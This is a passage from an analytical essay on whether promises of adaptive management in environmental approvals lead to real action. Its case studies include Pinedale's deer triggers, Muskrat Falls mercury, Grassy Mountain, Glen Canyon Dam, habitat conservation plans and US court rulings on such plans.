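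After the 2009–10 count, the agency held a public meeting in Pinedale and proposed continuing work to improve the deer's habitat by fertilising, thinning and reseeding vegetation. It required no change to drilling. The agency's local manager, Shane DeForest, told High Country News that mitigation is meant to lessen an impact and is not guaranteed to eliminate it. He said there was no target for the number of deer, and he had promised not to stop winter drilling until the agency had thoroughly tested everything else. Richard Whitley, who had previously worked on adaptive management for the same agency, disagreed: "You can't call it adaptive management if you reach indicators and refuse to change."

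DeForest was following the plan fairly closely. The plan put habitat work ahead of any change to drilling, so when a trigger was crossed, the agency could respond as promised without changing the drilling. Whitley's complaint is really about what the agency agreed to in 2008.

The deer later recovered to slightly above the baseline, then fell again after a severe winter in 2016–17. At a public meeting on that decline, a resident asked which of the many mitigation attempts had succeeded. The Pinedale Roundup reported that Brandon Scurlock, a state wildlife official, listed fence changes, sagebrush mowing and other habitat projects, and then said, "I don't know how to measure success." When the count passed the trigger again in 2022, a board member asked what would come next, and a state biologist answered that they would continue the projects they had already planned.

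### Was it a good trigger?

The trigger also measured decline from a baseline of 2,856 deer, which left out earlier losses. Surveyors had counted 5,228 deer in 2001–02, soon after large-scale drilling began. By the baseline winters, that number had fallen by 45%, while the whole herd had fallen by about a quarter. With the 2001–02 figures as the baseline, the same rule would have called for a response in at least eight of the ten winters from 2006–07 to 2015–16, instead of two. The 2001–02 count was quite uncertain and a few of the eight winters are close calls, but the choice of baseline clearly made a large difference.

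The Sublette herd was also an awkward comparison. Sawyer and Nielson point out that the herd includes the Mesa deer, so a decline on the Mesa also lowers the herd count it is measured against. State officials then redrew the herd's boundary to include an area with about 4,000 more deer. This explains most of why the gap was still 18 points in 2015–16, even though deer on the Mesa had increased. Without the extra 4,000, the herd would have grown by about 7%, similar to the growth on the Mesa.

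The counts were also noisy. The trigger was a 15% fall from the baseline, or 428 deer, but the margin of error for the 2009–10 count was about 640 deer in either direction, so a single survey could pass or miss the trigger by chance. WyoFile reported that outside experts had reviewed the monitoring for each species and judged that it could never detect the declines that were supposed to trigger protection. This was too pessimistic for deer, whose count did pass the trigger. In 2010, surveyors increased the number of plots they sampled from 34 to 46 to get better estimates, one clear case of people at Pinedale changing their methods because of what they had learned.

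How much of the decline was due to gas is harder to establish. Over fifteen years, deer numbers trended down 36% on the Mesa, compared with 16% for the whole herd, and earlier research had found deer avoiding well pads. Sawyer and Nielson also compare the Mesa with a nearby winter range without gas development, where numbers held steady. But counts on that range began only in 2006, after the Mesa's steepest losses, and over the same ten winters the Mesa had no lasting decline either. Drilling probably did harm the deer, but the counts can't show by how much, and a company asked to shut down its rigs could rely heavily on that uncertainty to object.

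By 2025 the trigger had become a criterion for scoring grant applications. The Pinedale Anticline Project Office's *2025 Project Application Ranking Score Sheet* (2025) gives a habitat project up to 20 points if a trigger has been met or if the project is a priority for the office's board. County, state and federal agencies manage monitoring and mitigation together through the office. Much of its income comes from spud fees, which companies pay when they start drilling a well. In 2022 it received $495,000 for 66 wells. When drilling slows, the office has less money to repair the damage, while the existing wells and roads remain.

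In July 2026, expecting the fees to remain low, the board voted to cut back monitoring. According to the draft minutes of the Pinedale Anticline Project Office (2026), it will keep counting mule deer and pronghorn every year, stop monitoring noise and check other species only every five years. This should leave $1.8 million for projects after ten years, compared with $130,700 without the cuts. The board had a reasonable case for spending less on measurement and more on habitat. But for pygmy rabbits and several other species, the triggers in the draft matrix depended on changes over three consecutive years, which a survey every five years can't detect.

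The Pinedale plan had a baseline, annual deer counts, a threshold and a list of responses, which is far more than Olszynski found in most Alberta approvals. Crossing the threshold led officials to discuss the decline in deer numbers in public, and it directed money towards habitat. Officials did not slow the drilling, because the plan did not require them to at any level of decline.

### Elk Valley selenium and the refusal at Grassy Mountain

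Coal companies have long mined British Columbia's Elk Valley. Water running through their waste rock picks up selenium, which animals need in tiny amounts but which can stop fish from reproducing at higher levels. The water also deposits calcite, a mineral that can cement the gravel of a streambed. Teck, the main mining company there, submitted a water quality plan to the province in 2014. Maksimovic counted 110 references to adaptive management in it. By then the selenium was already in the rivers, and Ruhl thinks managers facing that kind of problem have no choice but to adapt.

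In neighbouring Alberta, the authorities could still choose whether to allow Benga Mining's Grassy Mountain mine, because it had not been built. The company proposed an open pit that would produce 4.5 million tonnes of steelmaking coal a year for about 23 years. It predicted $350 million in corporate income taxes and about $195 million in royalties. Olszynski, who appeared as an expert witness at the hearing, counted 560 references to adaptive management in the company's impact assessment, covering 18 environmental problems.

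One of those problems was selenium. Benga planned to put waste rock back into the mine and keep it under water, creating a saturated backfill zone where microbes would remove selenium from the water. Benga said it would have several years to adjust if the zone did not perform as expected. But as McLennan Ross' *Grassy Mountain and the Limits of Adaptive Management* explains, the company did not give enough detail about what it would do in those years, and the joint federal and provincial panel had little confidence in the promise.

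In 2021 the panel found that the mine was not in the public interest and refused the provincial applications, partly because Benga relied on adaptive management. The panel called the method a common and accepted way of dealing with uncertainty, but objected that Benga had used a commitment to adapt in place of information about the mine's effects and the measures that would control them. It accepted that Benga would monitor the water, but wanted reasons to believe that the company's later action would work.

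The Elk Valley probably made this easier to see. The panel called it "a cautionary example" and said it affirmed the importance of "preventing problems before they arise, rather than relying on adaptive management" once contamination has taken hold. Fitch and Agudelo (2021) also stress the precautionary principle's role in the decision. The Kearl panel had no comparable failure nearby when it accepted end pit lakes.

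Maksimovic is unsure whether Grassy Mountain marks a lasting change in what panels expect or whether Benga's application was simply too weak to approve. Both views have some support. The panel's reasoning would apply to any company that promises to adjust without explaining how, but an assessment with 560 such promises is unusually easy to reject. The panel was also deciding before Benga had built anything, when refusing would still have caused relatively little loss. At Pinedale, officials had to consider restricting companies that already had permits and nearly 2,000 wells.

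## Did they come at dams and under habitat permits?

The owner of a gas field can at least drill fewer wells next year. A dam owner can change how much water the dam releases, but some of a reservoir's worst effects come from flooding the land, which happens once.

### Muskrat Falls and the mercury problem

Muskrat Falls is an 824-megawatt hydroelectric dam on the lower Churchill River in Labrador, Canada. Nalcor Energy, the province's energy company, proposed it together with a larger dam upstream at Gull Island. People downstream worried that the reservoirs would add mercury to their food, according to the report of the Joint Review Panel (2011), which the federal and provincial governments had appointed. Bacteria in flooded soil turn mercury into methylmercury, a more toxic form. Methylmercury builds up along the food chain, so predatory fish and seals carry the most. Indigenous communities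 around Lake Melville, below the dam, eat both. At other northern reservoirs, mercury in fish peaked 5 to 16 years after flooding and took 30 years or more to return to normal.

Nalcor told the panel that the extra mercury was unavoidable. Clearing more trees before flooding would cut mercury in fish by only about 10%, and the company thought removing soil on a large scale was infeasible. The only mitigation or monitoring measure it listed for mercury in the reservoirs was to test the fish every year for the first ten years. If levels rose too high, officials could advise people to eat less fish. The panel objected that this puts part of the burden of producing the electricity on local people.

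Nalcor also predicted no measurable mercury effect in Lake Melville, and offered monitoring and adaptive management in case it was wrong. The panel found the prediction unsubstantiated. Federal scientists had detected mercury from Churchill Falls, a 1970s dam on the same river, in Lake Melville fish more than 300 kilometres from its reservoir. Churchill Falls also gave little reason to rely on monitoring. Nobody had measured mercury in the river before that dam, and researchers sampled the fish only once in its first 15 years of operation, so they may have missed the peak.

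Olszynski praised this panel for concluding that adaptive management cannot reduce an otherwise significant effect. The panel urged precaution because nobody had identified a feasible way to reverse mercury contamination. It recommended a full assessment of the downstream effects before flooding, and a federal pilot study of soil removal at another site. But it wanted the results of that study mainly for the decision on Gull Island, so they might have come too late for Muskrat Falls. According to ABlawg, the panel also wanted the adaptive management strategies written into a regulation authorising the project. The federal cabinet approved the project in March 2012 and had to justify the decision publicly because the panel had found significant harm.

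### How the chance to act passed

Nalcor still expected mercury to fall to background levels within Lake Melville, and promised in its *Muskrat Falls Mercury Info Sheet* (2015) to monitor every year until levels returned to normal. Federal scientists reviewed the company's monitoring in February 2016 and recommended another sampling site in the eastern part of the lake, according to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Methylmercury Workshop 2016* (2016). But a Harvard University study forecast that methylmercury in locally caught fish, birds and seals would probably rise up to tenfold, as battlefordsNOW reported in *Hydroelectric dams spike methylmercury risk for indigenous people*.

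In October 2016, protesters occupied the construction site and three people went on hunger strike. On 26 October, Premier Dwight Ball and three Indigenous governments and organisations agreed to set up an independent expert committee to advise on ways to reduce the mercury. The Auditor General of Newfoundland and Labrador reported on what happened to that advice in *Physical Mitigation of Muskrat Falls Reservoir Wetlands* (2021).

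The committee considered stripping soil from land that Nalcor had already cleared of trees, or capping wetlands with sand or clay. In March 2018 Nalcor's engineering consultant reported that either measure was feasible before the flooding planned for July 2019 if work started in August or September 2018 and continued through the winter.

On 10 April 2018 the committee recommended removing soil from 1,031 hectares and capping 39.5 hectares of wetland. All four voting members supported capping. The Innu Nation did not support removing the soil, and Amnesty International reported that the Nation was worried about where the soil would go. Removal would have cost an estimated $400 million to $750 million, compared with $12 million to $20 million for capping.

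Nalcor's representative had advised against both measures, but the company expected the government to order capping and found a cheap way to do most of it. A contractor building fish habitat near the largest group of wetlands already had roads, a camp and machinery in place. On 25 July Nalcor asked the province for permission to have the contractor cap 28 hectares of those wetlands, about 70% of the recommended area, for $5 million to $6 million.

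The provincial environment department put the request on hold. Nalcor's representative wrote three times in August to ask about it, warning that time was running out. On 29 August the deputy minister, the department's senior civil servant, directed that the request stay on hold until Cabinet had decided on the committee's advice. He met the premier the same day to discuss mercury monitoring but did not mention the request. The committee's former chair, Ken Reimer, offered his help by email in August and wrote again in September, but nobody replied.

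In October, Nalcor told department staff that the fish habitat work was nearly finished, but the staff did not tell their director. The contractor left on 1 November. Four days later, officials met to share information about the project, but Nalcor wasn't there because someone had left it off the email invitation. Cabinet finally considered the advice on 9 January 2019. It did not approve soil removal but wanted the capping to go ahead. When the deputy minister told Nalcor on 14 January, the company replied that it was too late. The government had taken four days to accept the committee's first set of recommendations, which mostly asked for studies, and nine months to decide on the second.

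Newfoundland and Labrador Hydro's *Methylmercury Water Sampling Update June 2022* (2022) reports that the reservoir began filling to its full level on 7 August 2019. By then, nobody had capped any wetland or removed any soil to reduce the mercury. Nalcor offered $10 million to each of the three Indigenous governments and organisations on the committee. Two accepted, but the Nunatsiavut Government, which represents Labrador Inuit, refused and said publicly that officials had missed the deadline on purpose. The Auditor General found no evidence that the delay was deliberate, but found no plausible reason for it either.

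### Why flooding closed the window

Before flooding, a crew could work on the wetlands from solid ground, especially in winter when the ground was frozen. Afterwards the wetlands would be underwater, and the consultant advised against capping them then because of the danger to workers. Covering the soil later also wouldn't remove methylmercury that fish had already absorbed.

Officials could find out how much mercury the reservoir produced only by monitoring it after the flooding, and by then they no longer had a practical way to limit the mercury at its source.

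Officials also seem to have acted more slowly because they hoped to correct the problem later. The deputy minister and his senior adviser believed that capping after flooding was a real option, although the consultant had called it risky and never studied it in detail. The Auditor General thought this belief may have lessened any sense of urgency. This is the clearest evidence at Muskrat Falls that promises of later action can do harm even when everyone is sincere.

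The missed capping may not have made much difference to the mercury. The estimated benefit in one model was about a 2% reduction, and a later deputy minister said the monitoring results suggested it was even smaller. Reimer thought the low estimates were misleading because they ignored how much organic carbon lay beneath the wetlands. The Auditor General did not assess the science, so the audit is better evidence of how the government handled a deadline than of how much harm the delay caused.

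Mercury monitoring has continued. WSP's *2024 Muskrat Falls Environmental Effects Monitoring* (2025) describes annual sampling that will continue until mercury has peaked and begun to fall. Dillon Consulting's *2024 Annual Muskrat Falls HHRA Report* (2025) estimates the health risk to people from the mercury measured in fish and seals that year. If this reservoir behaves like earlier ones, mercury will peak between about 2024 and 2035. Officials can still warn people about what they eat, or compensate them, but the cheapest opportunity to limit the mercury itself has passed.

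### Glen Canyon Dam

At Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona, managers are dealing with harm that began decades ago. The dam has held back the Colorado River above the Grand Canyon since 1963. It traps the sand that used to rebuild the canyon's beaches, and for most of its history it has released cold, clear water into a river whose native fish evolved in warm, muddy water. In 1992 Congress told the Interior Department to operate the dam in ways that protect the canyon. In 1997 the department set up an adaptive management programme, in which agencies, states, tribes, electricity customers and environmental groups advise it on water releases.

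The programme's best-known experiments are artificial floods. In spring 1996 operators released about 45,000 cubic feet of water per second for a week, to lift sand from the riverbed and leave it on the banks. The flood built new beaches, but many soon eroded. Planners had assumed that sand from tributaries would pile up on the riverbed for years between floods. Researchers found that the river carried most of this sand away within months, and that the flood had built beaches largely by taking sand from existing sandbars.

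This meant that a flood should come soon after a tributary delivered fresh sand. Operators ran more floods in 2004 and 2008. In 2012 the department adopted a protocol that ties floods to the amount of new sand in the river, and it has held several more since. The protocol is a real correction, but it took 16 years, and the floods can only rearrange the limited sand that enters below the dam.

Lawrence Susskind, Alejandro Camacho and Todd Schenk (2010) were much less impressed. In *Collaborative Planning and Adaptive Management in Glen Canyon*, they called the programme a cautionary tale. They found that after more than ten years of meetings and expensive research, the dam still had no long-term plan, conflict continued outside the programme, and the river ecosystem was still in danger. They blamed unclear goals, a poor method for choosing participants, and the lack of agreed procedures for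 establishing facts and reaching consensus.

The department adopted a 20-year plan in 2016, so the complaint about a missing plan is out of date. The complaint about goals is harder to answer, because water that bypasses the turbines during a flood generates no electricity, and better data can't settle that conflict. The worry about cover for approval hardly applies here, since nobody used the programme to get the dam built and ending it wouldn't bring back the old river. The main danger is that people keep studying the river to avoid changing the releases.

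### The Columbia River salmon plans

The federal dams on the Columbia River and its main tributary, the Snake, fall between the two. They are decades old, but every year they still kill young salmon on the way to the sea. Under the Endangered Species Act, the federal fisheries agency has to judge whether the dams' planned operations would jeopardise the protected salmon and steelhead trout. Each of its opinions therefore works as a new approval for several more years of harm.

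A federal court in Oregon rejected four of these opinions:

| Opinion | Rejected | A main problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2003 | The agency counted on future measures that were not reasonably certain to happen |
| 2004 | 2005 | It treated much of the dams' effect as a given and left it out of the judgement |
| 2008, with a 2010 supplement | 2011 | It relied on habitat projects after 2013 that nobody had yet identified |
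| 2014 | 2016 | It used a flawed test of recovery and relied on uncertain benefits from habitat work |

In 2009 the agencies did try to make their promises more specific by adding an adaptive management plan with numerical triggers for falling fish numbers. If the fish declined far enough, the agencies would take further measures, the last of which was to study whether to breach dams on the lower Snake River. The order was similar at Pinedale, where the change that would cost the operators most also came last.

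Some of the clearest changes at the dams came from the court. In 2005 the judge ordered more summer spill, which is water sent over a dam so that young fish avoid the turbines. In 2017 his successor ordered more spring spill. Neither judge waited for the agencies to agree that their own measures had failed.

In December 2023 the federal government, two states, four tribes and several conservation groups agreed to pause the litigation while the federal government paid for salmon restoration and studied how to replace the services of the lower Snake dams. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in June 2025. The groups returned to court and in October 2025 asked for an order changing how the dams operate, so the question was before a judge again going into 2026.

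### Habitat permits and the No Surprises rule

The Endangered Species Act normally forbids killing or harming protected animals, even by accident during lawful work. A landowner who wants to log or build where these animals live can apply for a permit, and the application must include a habitat conservation plan for limiting and making up for the harm. Most of these permits allow new harm, and some last 50 years or more.

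Landowners were reluctant to sign up if the government could demand more later. In 1994 the Interior Department announced a "No Surprises" policy, which became a formal rule in 1998. As long as the landowner carries out the plan properly, the government will not demand more land, water or money, or new restrictions on the use of natural resources, beyond what the plan provides. This applies even if something unforeseen happens to the species.

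An imaginary timber company has a 50-year permit, with a plan that requires it to leave a 30-metre strip of trees along every stream to protect a rare salamander. In year 15, monitoring shows that the salamander needs 60 metres. If the plan requires wider strips when the salamander count falls below a certain number, the company has to leave the extra trees. If it doesn't, the company doesn't have to act on the finding, and the government generally has to persuade it or find the money and land elsewhere.

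So the rule still allows adaptation, but the parties have to write the possible changes into the plan before they know which ones they will need. *The Changing Face of HCPs*, an article in a federal bulletin in 2000, gave the government's defence of combining the two, which was that agreed responses give landowners certainty because they know in advance what changes the government may ask for. That seems right for foreseeable problems, but it helps less with real surprises, and landowners have good reason to keep the list of possible changes short. The article also conceded that many plans included some contingency planning but typically lacked the formal monitoring and feedback that good adaptive management needs.

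Ruhl was blunter in *Regulation by Adaptive Management*. He wrote that probably no regulatory programme needs adaptive management more than endangered species conservation, but that "the adaptive energy is being sucked dry" from the habitat plans. ABlawg raises a further objection to relying on adaptive management when issuing a permit at all, because officials must find that the permit will not jeopardise the species, and a promise to adapt implies they are not yet sure.

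### What Camacho found

The broadest early assessment is Camacho's *Can Regulation Evolve?* (2007). Other scholars had praised habitat plans as a model of flexible, cooperative regulation, but nobody had evaluated the programme systematically. Camacho drew on scientific studies of the plans, interviews and surveys of agency officials, newspaper investigations and unpublished biological databases. He concluded that the programme was pioneering but defective, and called it a case of "maladaptive management".

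Camacho's main complaint was about the regulators. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Habitat Conservation Plan program mismanaged, law professor writes*, he found that agencies such as the Fish and Wildlife Service did not systematically review whether their programmes worked, so they lacked the information to tell good approaches from bad ones. This is a second way learning can fail. Even if one timber company discovers that 30 metres is too narrow, the next company's plan may repeat the mistake unless someone collects and compares the results. Camacho proposed that agencies treat regulation itself as an experiment.

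This doesn't show that most plans harmed the species they covered. If agencies don't review the results, it is hard for anyone to prove that a plan succeeded or failed. There is also a reasonable case for the bargain with landowners. Without some assurance, many might never have applied, and a landowner who fears future restrictions may clear the habitat before a protected animal turns up. An imperfect plan could be better for the salamander than cleared land.

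In *Visionary But Flawed Program Needs to Evolve* (2016), Camacho also credited the programme with fundamentally changing wildlife management in the United States, and wrote that the spread of the plans may even have saved the Endangered Species Act from repeal. Camacho, Taylor and Kelly used research, interviews and group discussions to study plans that cover whole areas and involve several agencies in *Lessons From Areawide, Multiagency Habitat Conservation Plans in California* (2016). They thought such plans had made a more comprehensive and adaptive approach possible, though each design involved trade-offs. The managers of a regional plan may be able to protect different land if their first choice disappoints, while a single landowner has only its own.

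Climate change makes a fixed bargain riskier, because the habitat a species needs may move before a permit expires. Doremus and a co-author wrote in 2015 that key federal rules and guidance conflicted with considering climate change in habitat plans. They recommended revising the rules and guidance and using adaptive management more.

As a last resort, the government can revoke a permit if continuing the permitted activity would jeopardise the species and nobody has fixed the problem in time. Revocation could still save a good deal of forest if a timber company were in year 15 of a 50-year permit, but it would prevent almost no further damage if a developer had built all the houses in the first five years.

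## When have courts accepted a promise to adjust?

Opponents usually sue soon after an agency approves a project, before anyone has had much chance to keep or break a promise to adjust, so the judge reviews a written plan. Court decisions are good evidence of which promises can support an approval, but weaker evidence of which plans work. Ruhl and Fischman warn that a judge who upholds AM-lite, the diluted form of adaptive management they found in many plans, has ruled only that it broke no particular legal rule, not that it is good conservation.

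### Counting the cases

In May 2010 Ruhl and Fischman searched two legal databases for US federal decisions containing the phrase "adaptive management" and found 120. They narrowed these to the 69 in which someone had challenged adaptive management of the environment or natural resources. In most of them, the judge used the phrase only to describe the project and decided the case on other grounds. Only 31 dealt with whether the adaptive management was legal.

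The government lost more than half of the 31 cases. That is a poor record, since US judges normally defer to an agency's expertise, but Ruhl and Fischman caution that not every loss was about adaptive management. The Forest Service's 2004 plan for the Sierra Nevada forests failed in court because the agency had considered too few alternatives, while a judge upheld the adaptive part. Agencies also do worse in natural resource cases than in most others. In one study of 729 challenges to Forest Service decisions, the agency won only 57.6%.

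The 31 decisions aren't a representative sample of plans, either, because they leave out plans that nobody challenged and disputes that ended without a ruling on the point. Groups with limited money presumably sue over the plans that look weakest, so the losses don't show that most adaptive management plans were illegal.

Agencies did much better in the cases covered by a later memorandum, *Adaptive Management and NEPA in the Courts*, by Hart, Glicksman and Peyronnin. Its appendix summarises 24 cases, and in 21 of them the judge sided with the agency on adaptive management. Most of these rulings came after the 2010 search, so agencies may have learned to write better plans. But the memorandum is mainly about NEPA, which only requires agencies to follow a procedure, and its list leaves out at least one important loss.

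Fischman and Ruhl later reviewed opinions up to the start of 2015 and concluded that judges had developed a sophisticated understanding of adaptive management. In many of the opinions, judges explained what a better plan would need. Judges who rejected a plan were careful to criticise that plan and not the method. One California judge came close to requiring adaptive management in habitat conservation plans, because a permit that lasts for decades needs some way to deal with surprises.

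### Two fish in the same delta

The most detailed judicial discussion comes from Oliver Wanger, a federal judge in California. Within a year he rejected one adaptive management plan and accepted another for the same waterworks.

The waterworks move water through the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta to farms and cities further south. Before the federal and state operators could adopt their long-term operating plans, two wildlife agencies had to judge whether the plans would jeopardise protected fish. The Fish and Wildlife Service assessed the risk to delta smelt, and the federal fisheries agency assessed the risk to salmon and steelhead. Both found jeopardy unlikely, relying partly on adaptive management.

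The delta smelt, a small fish that lives nowhere else, fell to its lowest recorded numbers in autumn 2004. Meanwhile, the operators were planning to raise the maximum water diversion at one intake by 27%, and eventually by 54%. The Fish and Wildlife Service recognised that the existing protections might be inadequate, but decided that extra measures, including an adaptive management protocol, would make up for any shortfall.

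The protocol used a "risk assessment matrix", a set of criteria for deciding when the smelt were in trouble. If the criteria were satisfied, a working group had to meet and consider changes to the pumping, but it did not have to recommend any, and nobody had to make any. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Kempthorne* (2007), Judge Wanger of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that this was not enough, because officials could follow the whole process and still do nothing for the fish. He did not accuse them of planning to ignore their duty.

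Ruhl and Fischman point out that this plan was far more detailed than most AM-lite plans. It had thresholds and a compulsory procedure to follow when they were crossed, but it didn't require that the procedure lead to any action.

California's water department tried to defend the protocol with a scientist's account of how officials had used it since the approval. Wanger refused to consider that part of his statement, because a court must judge an agency's decision on the record the agency had at the time. So even if the working group had responded well to every warning, the court could not have counted that in the plan's favor. This is hard on officials who intend to keep their promises, but a judge deciding at the start can assess only the written commitments.

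The government also asked Wanger to dismiss or pause the case because it had started a new review of the smelt. But it intended to keep running the pumps under the old opinion until it finished the review, which it expected to do in July 2008. Wanger refused, writing that the smelt seemed to be in growing danger and that officials had been studying the question for almost a decade.

The Fish and Wildlife Service issued its new opinion in December 2008. The Water Education Foundation's *Judge Wanger Rulings* reports that the agency now found the same coordinated pumping likely to jeopardise the smelt. The reversal shows how much could depend on treating a promise to consider changes as protection. It doesn't prove that the first opinion was wrong on its own evidence, because officials had more data on the decline by then.

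### Why the salmon plan passed

In the Sacramento River, salmon eggs and newly hatched salmon start to die when the water reaches 57°F (14°C), and none survive at 62°F. The fisheries agency's opinion therefore limited the average daily temperature to 56°F in a stretch of the river below Shasta Dam from 15 April to 30 September. The operator could meet the limit by releasing cold water from deep in the reservoir.

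The limit stayed the same each year, but the stretch of river it protected did not. It depended on how much water colder than 52°F was in the reservoir on 1 May:

| Cold water in the reservoir, in millions of acre-feet | How far downstream the limit applied |
|---|---|
| More than 3.6 | Bend Bridge, the furthest point |
| 3.3 to 3.6 | Jellys Ferry |
| Less than 3.3 | Balls Ferry, the nearest point |

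If the operator expected to miss the limit even at Balls Ferry, it had to consult the fisheries agency before telling its customers how much water they would get that year. The fisheries agency could then object to deliveries that would use up the cold water. Officials had already adjusted water allocations in eight of the ten years before the opinion.

In *Pacific Coast Federation of Fishermen's Associations v. Gutierrez* (2008), Judge Wanger of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted these measures as definite and enforceable. They were mandatory conditions of the document that shielded the operators from liability for killing protected fish. An operator that ignored them would lose that protection and could face civil or criminal penalties.

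The salmon plan was more flexible than this suggests, because in a dry year officials could respond to a shortage of cold water by protecting less of the river. The environmental groups also complained that the opinion had turned a required reserve in Shasta Reservoir, 1.9 million acre-feet at the end of September, into a mere "target". Wanger answered that the operator had to reopen consultation if it forecast a smaller reserve. He also noted that most salmon nests were above Balls Ferry, so shortening the protected stretch would hurt the fish less than the lost distance implies.

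Much of the response to a bad salmon forecast was therefore more talks, as it was for the smelt. But the salmon talks had to happen before the operator promised the water to anyone, and a legally binding temperature limit applied in the meantime, while no such limit applied when the smelt group met.

Definite terms don't guarantee a good result. The temperature limit applied only when forecasts showed that the operator could meet it, and a permit condition can't add cold water to a reservoir. Wanger also left most of the biology to the agencies. He examined closely whether someone would have to act on a bad forecast, but he deferred to the agency on whether the measures would work, noting that reasonable experts differed.

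The court still rejected the salmon opinion because the fisheries agency had ignored climate change and assumed that river conditions from 1922 to 1994 would continue for another 25 years. The agency had a respectable plan for adjusting, but that could not make up for leaving climate change out of its forecast.

Even when a limit is precise, the agency has to be able to explain it. In May 2010, according to Ruhl and Fischman, Wanger sent back a later salmon opinion because its restrictions on water flow were arbitrary.

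### The Natomas Basin and the duty to show results

When Wanger rejected the smelt plan, he contrasted it with a habitat conservation plan for the Natomas Basin, near Sacramento, which allowed developers to build on land used by protected species. Nobody knew exactly where or when they would build, or how well the conservation measures would work. Another judge had approved the adaptive part of the Natomas plan in 2000, although he overturned the permit on other grounds.

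The Natomas plan required conservation measures from the start and set numerical objectives for them. Managers could later change which land they bought, how large the reserves were and how farmers worked the land. Wanger thought the requirements and objectives made the plan much firmer than the smelt plan, but Ruhl and Fischman say the Natomas plan was the vaguer of the two.

They may be right about the drafting, but Wanger's distinction is still sensible. Land that managers have already bought protects some animals even if nobody adjusts the plan, whereas the protocol could have protected the smelt only if the working group, and then the operators, chose to act.

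Ruhl and Fischman conclude from these cases that even an elaborate procedure for adapting cannot replace a showing that the project will meet a substantive standard. The agency needs reasonable certainty, which is less than proof but more than a promise to work towards compliance if conditions get worse.

Other judges have applied the same rule well away from rivers:

- The Fish and Wildlife Service wanted to end federal protection for Yellowstone's grizzly bears, and relied on future monitoring to catch any problems. The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, ruled against it in 2011. In a passage that Hart and colleagues quote, the judges wrote that "it is not enough to invoke 'adaptive management' as an answer to scientific uncertainty".
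- A company was building wind turbines on a ridge where they were likely to kill endangered Indiana bats. Its state permit required it to consult a committee about the "potential for adaptive management". A judge stopped construction because this was too discretionary to take the place of a federal permit to harm the bats.
- In Florida, a judge held that an adaptive approach to phosphorus in storm water did not satisfy the Clean Water Act, which requires specific limits on discharges.

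### When the law asks only for a study

NEPA has no comparable standard for results. An agency must take a "hard look" at a project's effects, but it may then approve a harmful project. In NEPA cases, courts decide whether a promise to adjust can replace some of that study.

In *High Sierra Hikers Association v. Weingardt* (2007), the judge ruled that a plan to monitor and respond to problems didn't excuse the Forest Service from dealing properly with problems it already knew about. The agency had relied on such a plan when it loosened its limits on campfires in the high country of a California wilderness area. Its own record contained several warnings, including physical damage from the fires and their remains, and the risk that visitors would bring in foreign seeds and diseases with their firewood.

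In *Theodore Roosevelt Conservation Partnership v. Salazar* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. accepted an agency's use of adaptive management. The Bureau of Land Management had approved a plan for natural gas drilling across more than 270,000 acres of Wyoming. Opponents argued that the agency was using adaptive management to avoid evaluating the harm in advance. The court disagreed and held that NEPA does not require detailed, unchangeable mitigation plans for long-term development.

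Hart and colleagues emphasise how much the Wyoming plan contained. It set some fixed protections for every well and included a thirteen-page list of others that officials could choose from, such as surrounding a drilling site with hay or mulch to prevent erosion. The agency gave reasons for each. The plan also set goals, including keeping migration routes working and preserving an "adequate" amount of undisturbed winter range for big game.

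But the plan set no numerical threshold for "adequate" and left a review team to work out measurable criteria later. The court could accept this because the plan did not authorise any particular well. A company still had to submit a drilling plan for each site, and officials would decide at that point which protections to require.

Lawyers call this arrangement tiering. An agency studies a whole programme first and leaves local details to later, shorter studies. Ruhl and Fischman think tiering suits adaptive management well, and it best explains why the California and Wyoming cases ended differently. The Forest Service's new rules let people light the fires, while the Wyoming plan still required another decision before drilling could begin.

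That later decision is useful only if officials are really free to say no. By the time a company applies to drill a particular well, it may have spent heavily on the field, and officials will have already approved the programme. Ruhl and Fischman raise a similar worry about the National Elk Refuge, also in Wyoming. Feeding the elk had strong local support, but the refuge's managers planned to phase it out and reduce the winter population. Their plan promised a "structured framework" of criteria for doing so but did not describe it. A judge upheld the plan anyway in 2010.

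An agency has to show more when it relies on a promise to adjust to avoid a full environmental impact statement. It can prepare a shorter study instead if it finds that the project will have no significant impact, a finding similar to that of insignificance in the Canadian road and mine cases. In a full statement the agency need only discuss mitigation, but if it relies on mitigation to reach a finding of no significant impact, it has to show that the harm will stay below the level of significance.

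In 2006 a judge rejected this kind of finding for a project to deepen the shipping channels of New York Harbor. The Army Corps of Engineers had promised to monitor the work and to consider changing how it dredged. But it had no standards for judging the results, and it named no other dredging method it might use. The Environmental Protection Agency was cleaning up contaminated sediment in the same harbor, and its project manager had warned that the dredging would probably delay the cleanup.

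Eight years later, another judge accepted a finding of no significant impact for oil and gas development in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. The main worry was the effect on an elk herd. The plan set seven measurable standards, including herd size and calf survival, and had a team to check them. If the elk were doing badly, the team could choose from six responses, such as closing unnecessary roads or limiting work where elk spend the hardest months. Studies showing that elk avoid roads supported the choice of measures.

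Comparing the harbour and elk herd cases shows roughly what judges look for under NEPA, which Hart and colleagues list as a monitoring method, thresholds for considering action and a set of measures to choose from. A full impact statement can also fall short. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit faulted one for a gold mine expansion in Nevada, where pumping might affect springs and streams. The mining company was to write a detailed plan for replacing the water if monitoring showed a need, but the judges objected that the agency had never assessed whether the replacement would work.

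None of these rulings required a real experiment. Ruhl and Fischman note that the law generally doesn't require one and that courts won't impose one, so managers may learn very little from a plan that satisfies a judge.

### Dropping the monitoring

Agencies have also used adaptive management to justify weakening monitoring. The Northwest Forest Plan, adopted in 1994, covers about 24.4 million acres of federal land in Washington, Oregon and northern California. It allowed logging but required surveys for certain species before some logging could begin. Judges repeatedly blocked timber sales when officials failed to meet these requirements.

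The Bureau of Land Management later decided that it no longer needed to survey for the red tree vole, a small rodent that spotted owls eat, and argued that the plan's adaptive management provisions allowed the change. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit disagreed and stopped the timber sales involved, holding that the agency had to amend the plan formally before dropping such a basic protection. Hart and colleagues explain that the agency's position was especially awkward because it had earlier rejected much the same change for lack of data.

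The same forest plan sometimes helped officials. When new information about forests and wildlife emerged, opponents of a timber sale demanded a new impact statement. In 1999 a judge refused to order one, partly because the plan already included ways to respond to new information. An agency that commits itself to monitoring can therefore avoid repeating some studies.

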